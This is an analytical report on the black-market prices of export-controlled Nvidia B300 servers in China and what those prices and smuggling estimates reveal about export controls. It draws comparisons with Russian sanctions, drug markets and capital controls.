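Nvidia publishes no price for the B300, so every American price is an estimate, a recollection or a dealer's listing. The highest is three times the lowest. The last column of the table shows a Chinese price of $3 million divided by each American price.

| American price | Origin | Chinese price as a multiple | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About $400,000 | Financial Times, June 2026 | 7.5 | Thubron |
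| About $550,000 | Two anonymous sources, April 2026 | 5.5 | The Standard |
| $500,000–600,000 | Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, November 2026 | 5.0–6.0 | The Insider |
| About $600,000 | Financial Times, international price, autumn 2026 | 5.0 | Tom's Hardware |
| $770,000–1.2 million | Third-party listings in the South China Morning Post, about December 1, 2026 | 2.5–3.9 | Freedom Bunker |

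Part of the spread comes from configuration. "B300 server" can mean Nvidia's own complete system, the DGX B300, or a machine that a partner such as Supermicro or Dell builds around the same eight GPUs. Customers also choose the processors, memory, network cards and warranty. The listings range from $770,000 to $1.2 million depending on the hardware partner, a difference almost as large as the price Reuters' sources gave in April.

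Some of the remaining differences are due to dates. The American price rose from $500,000 to $550,000 between late 2025 and April 2026. Caijing still used $550,000 in October, and the New York Post did in November, after months of scarce GPUs and memory. Both may have repeated the April figure, in which case three publications rely on the same two people. The $400,000 figure is harder to explain, since it is below even the late-2025 price. It may describe a machine with fewer components or come from an old quote.

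Customers also differ, because a large order from an authorized dealer costs less per server than one machine from a reseller's web page.

The right American price for comparison is the one the Chinese buyer would have paid without the control. For a small firm in Shenzhen that wants one server now, that is probably a reseller's listing, which makes the Chinese price 2.5 to 3.9 times the American one. For a company that would have ordered hundreds from Dell, $550,000 to $600,000 is a better guide, and the multiple is 5.0 to 5.5. If the $3 million Chinese price includes 13 percent VAT, removing the tax lowers the two ranges to 2.2 to 3.4 and 4.4 to 4.8.

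Traders don't treat tax consistently. Caijing describes a September sale of AMD servers in which the seller would bear only 10 percentage points of the 13 percent tax, and the two sides haggled over the rest.

Uncertainty about the American price matters less for the trend. The Chinese price rose from 4 million to 22 million yuan in a year. It is 2.5 times even the highest American listing, compared with a ratio of 1.1 in late 2025.

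### Advertisements, middlemen and scams

The New York Post could not verify the listings on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, that it reported in November 2026, Hindustan Times notes. An account called "Compute Sisters" showed a woman handling a server in a warehouse. Another account asked 23 million yuan and claimed that buyers were already queuing, according to 世界新聞網's *中國網紅秀Nvidia禁售伺服器 喊價300萬元 比美國貴5倍*. A person in Shenzhen's technology industry told the Post that anyone on WeChat who claims to have stock is basically a middleman.

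Dir.bg's *Американските санкции не спират търговията с чипове на Nvidia в Китай* says that The Washington Post's reporters saw RTX 5090 and RTX PRO 6000 cards that month but also could not verify that any B300 server was available. Some sellers at the Huaqiangbei market asked for a deposit before they would show the chips. Two newspapers found prices of $3 million or more, but neither confirmed that a server was for sale.

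Middlemen distort the apparent number of servers on offer more than the price. Suppose an owner asks 15 million yuan for one server, and ten brokers each advertise it for 200,000 more. A reporter who calls all eleven hears of what seem to be eleven servers, at an average price of 15.18 million. That average is only about 1 percent too high, but all eleven quotes are for the same server and in effect count as one.

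Honest commissions are small. One broker in the Caijing story hoped to earn 5,000 USDT, a dollar-linked cryptocurrency, on each server, about 33,500 yuan or 0.2 percent of the price. Traders who buy servers and resell them add far more to the price.

An asking price can also leave out part of the deal. The same broker found a woman who said she had a B300 in stock, but the owner would sell it only to a buyer who also ordered eight more for later delivery. At the September prices of 15 million yuan from stock and 10.3 million on order, the nine servers would average 10.8 million each, but a survey would record 15 million. The broker rejected the condition and had not sold a server after two months of trying.

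Some buyers are fake too. Sellers often ask for proof of funds, and one supposed customer sent the broker fake screenshots of large bank transfers. Another said he was from a local fire-safety association and stopped replying when the broker asked for documents. Sellers who can't tell such people from real customers may think demand is stronger than it is and ask for higher prices.

Scams can pull recorded prices down as well as up. In June 2026 TechSpot's *Scammers are selling fake RTX 4090 graphics cards with plastic GPU dies* described a Chinese dealer who paid 1,500 yuan (about $221) for a second-hand card with fake GPU and memory chips. An automated survey of online prices would have recorded a very cheap RTX 4090. Servers are harder to fake, so their buyers more often risk losing a deposit. Another trader in the Caijing story described an intermediary who fled abroad with more than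 8 million yuan that a company had paid for memory chips.

Sellers also advertise goods that haven't shipped yet. In July 2025 some distributors were already offering B300 servers, according to Tom's Hardware, although Nvidia and its partners began shipping them only that September.

Trade records rarely show whether an advertisement was real. TechRadar reports that the research firm WireScreen compared a Chinese reseller's advertisements for B300 servers with shipping data. The data showed that the reseller had exported semiconductors and servers but did not show who made the processors. WireScreen could not confirm that any shipment contained restricted chips.

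### Trade reports against documents

Documents can be unreliable too, but they are usually written for someone other than a buyer or a journalist. The best-documented Chinese price for a Blackwell server is still the Financial Times' $420,000 to $490,000 for a B200 server in July 2025, which rested partly on contracts and filings. The newspaper estimated that the seller with almost $400 million in sales had sold several hundred servers. That is loosely consistent with the reported prices, at which the same sum would buy about 820 to 950 servers.

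For *How Chinese entities are already using Nvidia's powerful H200 AI chips* (December 2025), Reuters reviewed more than 100 tenders and academic papers. These documents are good evidence that the chips were in use. For example, researchers at one state-backed laboratory and three universities wrote that they had trained a model on four H200s.

A tender is weaker evidence than a completed purchase because it records only what a buyer wants. Reuters reported that the universities had "bought or sought to acquire" H200s, and a June 2025 tender describes a plan for a hub in Xinjiang with more than 8,000 of them.

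One of the documents does imply a price. In October 2025, a company in Hubei province filed plans for a 307-million-yuan project to deploy 128 H200 servers for the telecoms company China Unicom. That comes to 2.4 million yuan per server, including any other purchases the project required. An owner cited by TrendForce had paid a similar amount, 2.45 million yuan, for an H200 system that February.

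**Procurement records.** C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The average is about $30,000 per chip, but the total covers more than one model, so the average can't be compared with the American price of any single model. The chips were also part of much larger contracts, and a supplier can put its profit on any item in a contract.

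C4ADS also traced 50 export shipments worth $13.4 million that ended up in Hong Kong or China between 2023 and 2025. Those values probably understate what the final buyers paid, because they come from trade data recorded en route, before the last resellers added their margin. C4ADS counted only chips named in the records, and thinks it almost certainly missed many.

Epoch AI's table of alleged smuggling cases gives resale values for three brokers' deals and the maker's price for two of them. Some of the evidence comes from interviews, so the table is only partly a check against documents.

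| Broker | Chips | Maker's price per chip | Resale price per chip | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie Zhou | About 2,000 | $25,000 | $51,500 | 2.1 |
| "Mike" | 4,800 | $37,500 | $47,900 | 1.3 |
| "William" | 2,400 | – | $50,000 | – |

The resale prices are within 8 percent of each other. They are also consistent with the prices of H100 servers in China between late 2023 and September 2024, which work out to $44,000–56,000 per chip. The ratios differ mainly because the maker's prices differ, so the American price is again the uncertain one.

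The $25,000 price may not come from an actual purchase. Two other cases in the table, with 5,600 and 10,000 chips, also come to exactly $25,000 per chip, which suggests that someone used a standard price to convert between chip counts and dollar values. Epoch itself says that resale prices could be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price.

In August 2026 prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, accused a group of obtaining 130 B300 servers under false pretenses and sending 74 of them to China. The Singapore newspaper Zaobao reports in *串谋走私AI服务器至大陆 台起诉英伟达美超微员工等九人* that the group's two organizers allegedly made $21,205,531 on those 74 servers after paying for them, or about $287,000 each. If they paid the American price of $500,000 to $550,000, their Chinese customers paid roughly $790,000 to $840,000 per server. That range falls between the prices in trade reports, which were $560,000 in late 2025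 and $1 million in April 2026.

聯合新聞網's *高階AI伺服器非法輸出案起訴8人 美超微未涉案協理「因拿封口費」成被告* gives the date of each shipment. Of the 74 servers, 66 had left Taiwan by February 12, before US prosecutors announced the Supermicro charges in March, and the other eight left in April. Even if each of those eight earned $450,000, the full difference between Chinese and American prices that month, the first 66 would still have earned about $267,000 each on average. In late 2025 the price difference was supposedly only $60,000.

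So either about half of the rise up to April came before the charges, or the 4 million yuan figure for late 2025 was too low. Either possibility weakens the case that the Supermicro prosecution caused the jump, though investigations that had begun by the end of 2025 could still have contributed.

The profit estimate is uncertain because the group may have paid less than the American price and prosecutors have yet to prove their case. It also leaves out freight, other expenses, and the 56 servers that customs stopped before export. At $500,000 each, those servers cost $28 million, more than the group allegedly made on the rest.

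Most indictments give no Chinese price. The $2.5 billion in the Supermicro case is the value of the maker's servers, and Epoch notes that the indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth of them in China.

In late November 2026, Bloomberg used a public warranty database to trace a GB300 NVL72, a rack with 72 Blackwell GPUs, to a data center in Shanghai. Freedom Bunker reports that a local company had pledged the rack to Shanghai Innovation Bank for a loan of $14 million. The loan comes to about $194,000 per GPU, or $1.56 million for eight. Banks rarely lend more than they could recover by selling the collateral, so if the rack was the only collateral, eight of its GPUs were probably worth at least $1.56 million to the bank. That is 1.3 times the highest American listing for a B300 server and 2.8 times the April price.

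If the bank lent 60 percent of the rack's value, eight GPUs were worth about $2.6 million, close to what traders were asking that autumn. But the 60 percent is a guess, and the bank may have counted other income or guarantees. A large rack also includes the links that join nine servers' worth of GPUs into one machine, so the comparison slightly overstates the value of a server.

Documents for the other loan, the one behind the disputed Moonshot contract, apparently list a B300 server at 13.5 million yuan in August 2026. An employee of a chip-services company told Caijing that a server ordered early that month cost $1.35 million, or 9.06 million yuan, for delivery in 8 to 12 weeks. Servers from stock cost over 15 million yuan in September. The loan valuation is plausible because it falls between these prices, though Lingmeixin, as the borrower, had a reason to choose a high one.

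### What a better series would need

A usable price series would first specify the product, for example a server with eight B300s and three terabytes of memory, delivered in Shenzhen within two weeks, including VAT. The analyst would request quotes for the same machine in the United States on the same day, from both a reseller and an authorized dealer, and publish the two American prices separately. For rents, the analyst would also specify contract length, networking and electricity.

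The analyst should also ask the same sellers each month. The three quotes from late November, 20, 22 and 23 million yuan, have a standard deviation of about 7 percent. If quotes vary that much and the analyst asks three different sellers each month, the monthly average can move by 11 percent just because the sellers changed (2 × √2 × 7 / √3). Asking the same three removes most of that noise, because a seller who is always expensive raises the average in both months. If one of them runs out of stock, the analyst should record that too, since dropping the seller would hide the shortage.

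Asking sellers about their last sale would give more reliable prices than asking what they charge today, and seeing an invoice would be better still. Serial numbers would show whether ten advertisements offer ten servers or one, but few sellers would reveal them now that Bloomberg has used the warranty database. Researchers will therefore probably keep learning what buyers paid for servers late, from courts and lenders. Rental payments should be easier to collect, because a customer can disclose what it pays without knowing how the provider got the server.

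## What have prices shown in Russia and in other controlled markets?

Russian companies also rent out GPUs that Western governments bar from export to Russia, and one large Russian cloud provider posts its rates online. Nobody appears to publish Russian rental prices regularly, so there is much less data than for China. Economists have measured price gaps for much longer in other controlled markets, including those for machine parts and cocaine.

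### Russian GPU rents

Yandex Cloud, part of one of Russia's largest internet companies, lists an A100 at $3.35 per GPU-hour before VAT from April 30, 2026, according to its *Compute Cloud pricing policy*. Each A100 comes with 28 virtual processors and 119 gigabytes of RAM, according to Yandex Cloud's *Graphics processing units (GPUs)*. These are billed separately and bring the rate to $3.87. Amazon charged between $1.88 and $4.00 for an A100 in September 2024, so the Russian rate is near the top of that range.

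Nebius is a closer match to Yandex Cloud. *Nebius GPU rental pricing* (gpu-cost.pages.dev, 2026) describes it as a European cloud on former Yandex infrastructure, and Nebius' *Platforms* shows that its A100 machines have the same processors and memory per GPU as Yandex's. The rates in Nebius' *Pricing for Compute Cloud*, an undated list, add up to $2.66 per GPU-hour. The same machine cost $3.44 in Yandex Cloud's *Compute Cloud pricing*, a list from before September 2023. If the two lists are from about the same time, Yandex's price was about 1.3 times Nebius'.

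Prices for the V100, the A100's predecessor, are a reason not to read much into that figure. On the same two lists, the V100 cost $2.00 at Yandex and $0.57 at Nebius, a ratio of 3.5. But Google Cloud's *GPU pricing* lists a V100 in the United States at $2.48, which is more than the $2.14 on Yandex's 2026 list. Prices at clouds outside Russia differ from one another by more than any plausible effect of the sanctions.

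Yandex does not identify the models of its newer chips. Its Gen2 has 80 gigabytes of memory, as do the H100 and the larger version of the A100, and its V4 has 141, like the H200. If Gen2 is an H100, its full rate of $6.68 was 2.4 times SemiAnalysis's H100 composite price of $2.82.

Other terms on the list suggest that the newer chips are scarce. Yandex rents out A100s for 60 percent less if the customer lets it take the machine back at any time. It offers no such discount on Gen2 or V4, presumably because few of them sit idle. Customers get Gen2 only on request, and the largest cluster is 160 GPUs.

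A posted price like this responds slowly to the market. The A100's dollar rate rose 12.5 percent between the 2023 and 2026 lists, exactly the increase that Yandex Cloud (2025) announced for its computing service and attributed to hardware, development and support costs. Over the same years, American H100 rents fell sharply and then rose again.

The dollar list is also for customers of Yandex's partner companies in Serbia and Dubai, while Russian firms pay in rubles. In a ranking of ten Russian GPU clouds, Cloud4Y (2026), itself one of the ten, lists the V4 at 1,016.90 rubles an hour with VAT. Without the 22 percent tax, that is 833.5 rubles, or 100 times the dollar rate of $8.335. At Cloud4Y's exchange rate of 88 rubles to the dollar, a Russian tenant pays $9.47 before tax, about 14 percent more than the dollar rate.

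Cloud4Y found public prices for only three of the ten providers. It also calculates the cost of four Yandex A100s using the V4's rate, which is about two and a half times the A100's, though it acknowledges that the V4 may be a different chip.

Sale prices are no better as a measure of export controls. Bloomberg reported, according to TechSpot, that an Indian pharmaceutical company shipped 1,111 Dell AI servers, most of them with H100s, to Russia between April and August 2024 at an average of $260,000 each. A similar server cost about $350,000 in China that September, but the Russian figure is an export price that excludes any resale markup. The buyers were two Russian trading companies, according to The Decoder's *Indian company ships $300 million worth of AI servers to Russia*.

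### Sanctioned goods in Russia

Customs records cover other sanctioned goods much better. The Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, BOFIT, used them to compare prices before and after the invasion. *Despite their 'no limits' friendship, Russia is paying a nearly 90% markup* (Ma 2025) reports that the median price Russia paid for sanctioned Chinese goods rose 87 percent from 2021 to 2024, against 9 percent for sanctioned goods from other countries. Russia spent 76 percent more on Chinese ball bearings and received 13 percent fewer, so each one cost about twice as much. BOFIT's researchers concluded that the sanctions had limited Russia's access to critical goods.

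Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025), in *Working Around Sanctions*, a brief for the French research center CEPII, compared the price of the same product from the same country across destinations. Russia's import prices rose 13 percent on average, and 122 percent for "strategic" goods, the ones most useful to its arms industry. Freight and insurance account for only 3 percent. They also ruled out re-exports of Western goods as the main cause and inferred that suppliers had widened their margins. A source close to the Russian government also complained to Reuters about suppliers' margins, calling some Chinese behavior "outright robbery," according to The Moscow Times (2026).

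Emlinger and Lefebvre found that other countries fully replaced Russia's lost Western supply for 73 percent of strategic goods. They conclude that sanctions hurt Russia through higher prices, not fewer imports. As one example, they show that the dollar value of Russia's tapered roller bearing imports rose. This is weak evidence that supply held up, because BOFIT found that the unit price nearly quadrupled, so Russia may have received fewer bearings.

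The choice of comparison price matters as much for Russia's imports as it does for B300 servers. In *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, a report for the Kyiv School of Economics' KSE Institute, Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) studied 50 types of goods on the West's "common high priority" list. They calculated each good's monthly price by dividing value by quantity, capped extreme prices, and compared what Russia paid with what others paid. In 2025 Russia paid about four times as much for Chinese goods as China's other customers did. Across all suppliers, it paid less than 1.5 times the world price for most of the war.

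Both can be true because they compare Russia's price with different baselines. If China's other customers pay $1 for a part, Russia pays $4 and the world average is $3, Russia pays 4 times as much as China's other customers and 1.33 times the world average. Risinger and Hilgenstock add that Russia already paid a premium on Chinese goods in 2021, perhaps because it ordered better versions or smaller quantities. They make no claim about causes.

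The timeline does not fit well with reading the premium as a gauge of enforcement. The premium did not jump in December 2023, when the Biden administration threatened sanctions on foreign banks that financed Russia's arms industry. It had doubled earlier that year, when the value of China's shipments rose sharply. For computer-controlled machine tools, the premium settled near 300 percent, yet these are the only group of goods on the list whose imports have risen since the controls began. If the quantity rose and not just the value, strong demand and a seller without rivals seem a more likely explanation than a tight control.

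*Decision to leave* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues, 2024) has the most careful design. It uses Russian customs records of individual shipments, including trademarks, up to the end of 2023. It compares Western brands with neutral brands of the same product in the same month, so a surge in demand for the whole product should not affect the result. Western-branded goods became about 25 percent more expensive relative to neutral ones, and direct trade in them fell by around 70 percent. For industrial and dual-use goods, sales through intermediaries in neutral countries replaced about a fifth of the lost trade, and neutral brands replaced another 23 to 40 percent.

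Even this estimate may be too low, because buyers who switch to neutral brands push up those prices too. A comparison of B300s with Huawei chips would have the same flaw. Chupilkin and colleagues also found that prices rose more for brands whose owners had pulled out of Russia than for those whose owners had stayed. This is a useful precedent for Nvidia's white list because it suggests that a maker's refusal to sell raises the cost of evasion beyond what the law does.

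| Source | Comparison | Russian price as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Ma | Sanctioned Chinese goods, 2024 against 2021 | 1.9 |
| Emlinger and Lefebvre | Strategic goods, since February 2022 against before | 2.2 |
| Risinger and Hilgenstock | Chinese goods, against China's other customers, 2025 | About 4 |
| Risinger and Hilgenstock | Goods from all suppliers, against the world price | Under 1.5 for most of the war |
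| Chupilkin and colleagues | Western brands, against neutral brands, since sanctions | About 1.25 |

Researchers draw opposite conclusions from such markups. BOFIT's researchers took them as a sign that the controls were working. *Use the financial system to enforce export controls on Russia*, from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, accepts that Russia pays significant markups but concludes from the recovery in imports that it still gets what it needs. FREE Network, summarizing Bruegel's work, puts Russia's 2023 imports of high-priority goods at $12.5 billion, 2 percent below the pre-war level. If prices had risen 87 percent across the board, that money would have bought about half as many goods as before the war. Risinger and Hilgenstock find that even the dollar value fell by more than half for an extended period.

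Better data to settle this may not become available. The Insider's *Covering their trail* found that Russian customs records for 2025 omit 180 categories of high-tech goods that earlier records included. Risinger and Hilgenstock rely on data reported by Russia's trading partners, but the United Arab Emirates does not report any.

### Illegal drugs

Drug researchers have used the method the longest. In *Risks and Prices* (1986), Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman argued that enforcement raises a drug's price mainly by making dealers demand payment for the risk of arrest, seizure and violence. They thought border seizures could do little to raise the street price, because a drug gains most of its value after it enters the United States. For example, if a gram of cocaine costs $15 when it lands and $100 on the street, seizures that raise the landed price by a third add $5, or 5 percent, to the street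 price, assuming dealers pass on the increase dollar for dollar.

This argument is weaker for GPUs. A B300 server already costs most of its final price when it crosses the border, and dealers in Shenzhen add a much smaller share of the final price than street dealers do. Smugglers should therefore pass on to Chinese buyers almost all of any cost that enforcement imposes.

The number of people behind bars for drug offenses in the United States grew about tenfold between 1980 and the 2000s, while cocaine and heroin became much cheaper. Kuziemko and Levitt (2004), in *An Empirical Analysis of Imprisoning Drug Offenders*, estimated that tougher punishment had left cocaine prices only 5 to 15 percent higher than they would otherwise have been. Other changes in the trade lowered prices by more than enforcement raised them, so anyone who looked only at prices would have wrongly concluded that enforcement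 had weakened.

Sudden shocks show up more clearly in prices, and then fade. In 1995, American authorities shut down two large suppliers of the chemicals used to make methamphetamine. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) found in *The War on Drugs* that the drug's price tripled, then returned to its old level within about four months. Purity recovered much more slowly. The B300's price was still rising seven months after the Supermicro charges, so either the GPU market recovers more slowly from such a shock, or new shocks and stronger demand kept pushing the price up.

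Most American studies of illegal drug prices use STRIDE, a database of drugs that federal agents and some local police bought or seized as evidence. Horowitz (2001), in *Should the DEA's STRIDE Data Be Used for Economic Analyses of Markets for Illegal Drugs?*, compared crack purchases in Washington, D.C., by federal agents and by the city's police. The two sets of purchases gave different price levels and trends, and he concluded that the data were unfit for economic analysis of drug markets. Arkes, Pacula and colleagues (2008) replied in *Why the DEA STRIDE Data Are Still Useful for Understanding Drug Markets* that the two agencies' data agreed once an analyst separated small purchases from large ones and used the purity that buyers expected, since buyers can't test a drug before buying it.

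GPU prices have the same weakness, because reporters who call a stallholder and reporters who read a loan contract sample different parts of the trade. Analysts should likewise not average the price of one card from a market stall with the per-GPU price of an order for fifty servers.

### Capital controls

Economists judge how well government restrictions on moving money across borders work by comparing prices at home and abroad. In *Capital Controls, Political Risk, and Deviations from Interest-Rate Parity*, Dooley and Isard (1980) compared interest rates on German marks inside West Germany with rates on marks held outside it in the early 1970s, when the country was trying to keep foreign money out. If, for example, a three-month deposit paid 8 percent in Frankfurt and 5 percent in Zurich, the control kept foreigners from earning the extra 3 points. Economists similarly compare the yuan's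 exchange rates in Shanghai and Hong Kong.

These series are much cleaner than anything for GPUs. A mark is the same in both cities, so there are no freight costs or quality differences to adjust for, and banks quote rates every day at which they will deal. Even so, Dooley and Isard attributed part of the gap to fear of future controls. A B300's sale price also reflects expectations of future controls, which is a reason to prefer short-term rents for measuring current ones.

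### How GPUs compare

| Feature | Restricted GPUs | Sanctioned goods | Illegal drugs | Deposits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traceable | By serial number | Partly, by brand and shipping records | Hardly | Yes |
| Makers | Nvidia above all | Many, including Chinese firms | Many | Many banks |
| Loss of value over time | Fast in most years | Usually slow | Slow in storage | None |
| Buyers | A few giants and many small firms | Mostly companies | Millions of individuals | Banks and companies |

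How long a price spike lasts probably depends most on the number of makers. A methamphetamine producer who loses one chemical supplier can find another, but every smuggled B300 comes from Nvidia, which can refuse to supply dealers who leak them. GPU supply should therefore recover more slowly than methamphetamine supply did in 1995. Serial numbers also help enforcement, since investigators can use them to trace a server long after its sale.

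Waiting out a crackdown is expensive when servers lose value quickly. A smuggler who holds a $600,000 server for six months loses about $80,000 if its value falls by 25 percent a year. In 2026 prices rose instead, and traders who held on to stock made money, which may have kept some servers off the market and raised prices further.

As buyers, Chinese AI companies most resemble the Russian factories that need machine tools, because both have urgent work and few substitutes. But a factory needs the machine on its own floor, whereas until November 2026 a Chinese company could rent a B300 abroad instead of paying the Shenzhen price.

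## What do prices and quantities together say about the controls?

Researchers who study Russia's imports can check prices against customs records of quantities, but nobody keeps such records for smuggled GPUs. The price gap alone is a poor guide to how much computing power the controls keep out, because the same gap can appear whether the controls block few servers or many. In the most thorough public estimate of the quantity smuggled, published in April 2026, Epoch AI put the chips smuggled into China through 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

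The median estimate for smuggled chips is roughly a third of China's AI computing power and 3 percent of the world's, which implies that China holds about 9 percent of the world total. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's computing power.

### Counting from both ends

Epoch AI estimated the quantity twice. The first method, diversion, adds up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say left legitimate supply in 2024 and 2025, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Almost nine tenths of them come from two cases, Supermicro with about 141,000 and Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, with about 111,000. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia had found only about 86,000 at its sites. Nobody has shown that the other 50,000 went to China, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

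Epoch therefore lets the number of Megaspeed chips that reached China vary between zero and 50,000, and the value of the Supermicro servers between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion. It cuts the total by about a fifth because some of the reports are probably wrong. It then divides the result by the share of smuggling that is detected, for which its median is 25 percent, with a 90 percent range of 10 to 80 percent (a footnote gives 10 to 60).

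Nobody has measured the detection rate. Epoch based its estimate on research on tax evasion, where authorities detect about 25 percent, and corporate fraud, where they detect about 33 percent. Epoch expects a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because investigators who catch a repeat smuggler can reconstruct the earlier shipments.

The assumed detection rate accounts for most of the uncertainty in Epoch's estimate, as a rough calculation shows. With midpoints for Supermicro and Megaspeed, the cases total about 190,000 H100-equivalents, or 150,000 after the discount for wrong reports. Dividing by a detection rate of 25 percent gives 600,000, while 10 percent gives 1.5 million and 80 percent gives 190,000. Epoch's full simulation has a similar range, 180,000 to 1.6 million, with a median of 530,000.

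The second method, resale, starts with the number of active brokers inside China, which Epoch assumes was 38 to 150 in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, when reporters published fewer counts. It also assumes that a typical broker sells between 204 and 12,000 chips a year, with a higher ceiling for the months of the H20 ban. For example, if 75 brokers sold 1,500 chips each, they would sell 112,500, and the chips that end users import without a broker would bring the total to about 137,000. This method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

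Epoch then averages random draws from the two simulations, giving more weight to diversion. The bottom of the combined range, 290,000, is higher than the bottom of either method's range. Averaging narrows a range this much only if the methods' errors are largely unrelated, but several cases appear in the evidence for both. The true uncertainty is therefore probably a little wider than the published range.

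### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

Two earlier estimates were lower. Grunewald and Fist's estimate for CNAS covered 2024. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy, added a projection for 2025. The table uses Epoch's summary of all three, with 90 percent ranges in brackets.

| Quantity | CNAS or ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000), CNAS | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
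| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000), ChinaTalk | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000), CNAS | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| H100-equivalents, 2025 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000), ChinaTalk | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |
| H100-equivalents, both years | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million), ChinaTalk | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

The estimates differ more in H100-equivalents than in number of chips because Epoch thinks the smuggled chips were newer. It assumes that 83 percent of the 2024 chips were of the H100's generation, compared with 67 percent in the CNAS model, and that about half of the 2025 chips were Blackwells.

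The three estimates are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch's resale method uses the CNAS assumptions about brokers. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical broker sells, the others are probably off in the same direction. Grunewald and Fist also tried a different method. They searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. They call these data patchy and probably unreliable, and middlemen who advertise the same server several times would inflate the total.

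### The premium in dollars

Analysts can use sales volume to convert a price gap into the total premium buyers paid. Chinese buyers reportedly spent $1 billion on smuggled chips in three months of 2025, when a B200 server cost about 50 percent more in China than in the United States. At that markup, a third of the price is premium, so buyers paid about $333 million above U.S. prices. At the same rate, a full year's spending would be $4 billion, including about $1.33 billion in premiums.

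Those three months fell during the H20 ban, when demand for smuggled chips was unusually strong, so multiplying by four may overstate the year. But reporters could count only the sales they found. Epoch converts the $1 billion into about 24,000 chips, or 96,000 a year, which is below the bottom of its own range for 2025. The table therefore also uses Epoch's quantities, at the same average price of about $41,700 per chip. A 10 percent markup is close to the B300's in late 2025, and 100 percent is the top of Epoch's range for resale prices.

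| Chips smuggled in 2025 | Total spending | Premium at a 10% markup | At 50% | At 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96,000 (the reported $1 billion, times four) | $4.0 billion | $0.4 billion | $1.3 billion | $2.0 billion |
| 110,000 (Epoch, low) | $4.6 billion | $0.4 billion | $1.5 billion | $2.3 billion |
| 280,000 (Epoch, median) | $11.7 billion | $1.1 billion | $3.9 billion | $5.8 billion |
| 751,000 (Epoch, high) | $31.3 billion | $2.8 billion | $10.4 billion | $15.6 billion |

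A premium of $1 billion to $6 billion for 2025 seems most likely, though $10 billion is possible. Chinese brokers kept some of it, so China as a whole lost less than the firms that bought the chips did.

No good figure exists for Chinese firms' total spending on AI hardware. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke in 2025 of a $50 billion Chinese AI market, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). He was complaining that he could not sell there, so the figure may be too high. A premium of $3.9 billion is 8 percent of that market and 22 percent of the almost $18 billion that China spent on H20s before the ban.

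The H20 purchases also point to a cost that the smuggling premium leaves out. Epoch counts those $18 billion of chips as about 220,000 H100-equivalents, or $82,000 each. The $1 billion of smuggled chips came to about 44,000 H100-equivalents, or $23,000 each. H20 buyers therefore paid 3.6 times as much for the same processing power as buyers of smuggled chips. Many H20 buyers wanted the chip for its memory, but for firms that needed processing power, the controls raised costs more through the cut-down legal chip than through the smuggling premium.

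Nobody has published how many restricted GPUs reached China in 2026. In October a B300 server cost about $2.2 million more in China than abroad. At that premium, about 1,800 servers, or 14,000 GPUs, would have been enough to match the total premium of $3.9 billion in 2025. If a crackdown had stopped nine tenths of the previous year's chips, Chinese firms could have paid $7.7 billion in premiums on the remaining 28,000, about twice the 2025 total.

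### What Jensen Huang conceded

Nvidia might be expected to know more about quantities than anyone, but until recently it publicly maintained that it had no evidence of diversion. On December 3, 2026, its CEO, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," as Los Angeles Times' *‘I need to be more careful’* (2026) reported. WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first public acknowledgment. Two days earlier, he had told House members in a closed session that some American AI chips had been diverted. Representative Gregory Meeks, quoted in WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026), said Huang did not specifically say that the chips were Nvidia's.

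Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang attributed the leak to "our customers' customers' customer," according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to anyone it believed would divert them. CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal* quotes him as having "great confidence" that Nvidia's customers do not send chips to China.

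The admission removes a reason to doubt that smuggling happens, but it doesn't help estimate how much. Huang could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or the revenue from them, according to *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), an account by the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority. He also said he did not believe Megaspeed had diverted chips. If he is right, the rough diversion estimate above falls from 600,000 H100-equivalents to about 430,000. His opinion is weak evidence, though, because he has acknowledged an affair with a former Megaspeed executive, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025 after Megaspeed had resisted inspections.

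Tracking the chips' locations may give better numbers on smuggling. Huang said that Nvidia had begun requiring customers to use chip-tracking software, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Grunewald and Fist recommended such location checks in 2025, partly because they would show the scale of smuggling. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require location tracking for advanced chips.

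### Do shortages show that the controls work?

McGuire argued in December 2025 that the controls do constrain Chinese AI firms. DeepSeek has repeatedly named computing power as its biggest constraint. American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centers as their Chinese competitors, a difference he attributes mainly to the Chinese firms' lack of chips. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, writes in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) that Chinese technology firms often call the chip shortage their greatest bottleneck.

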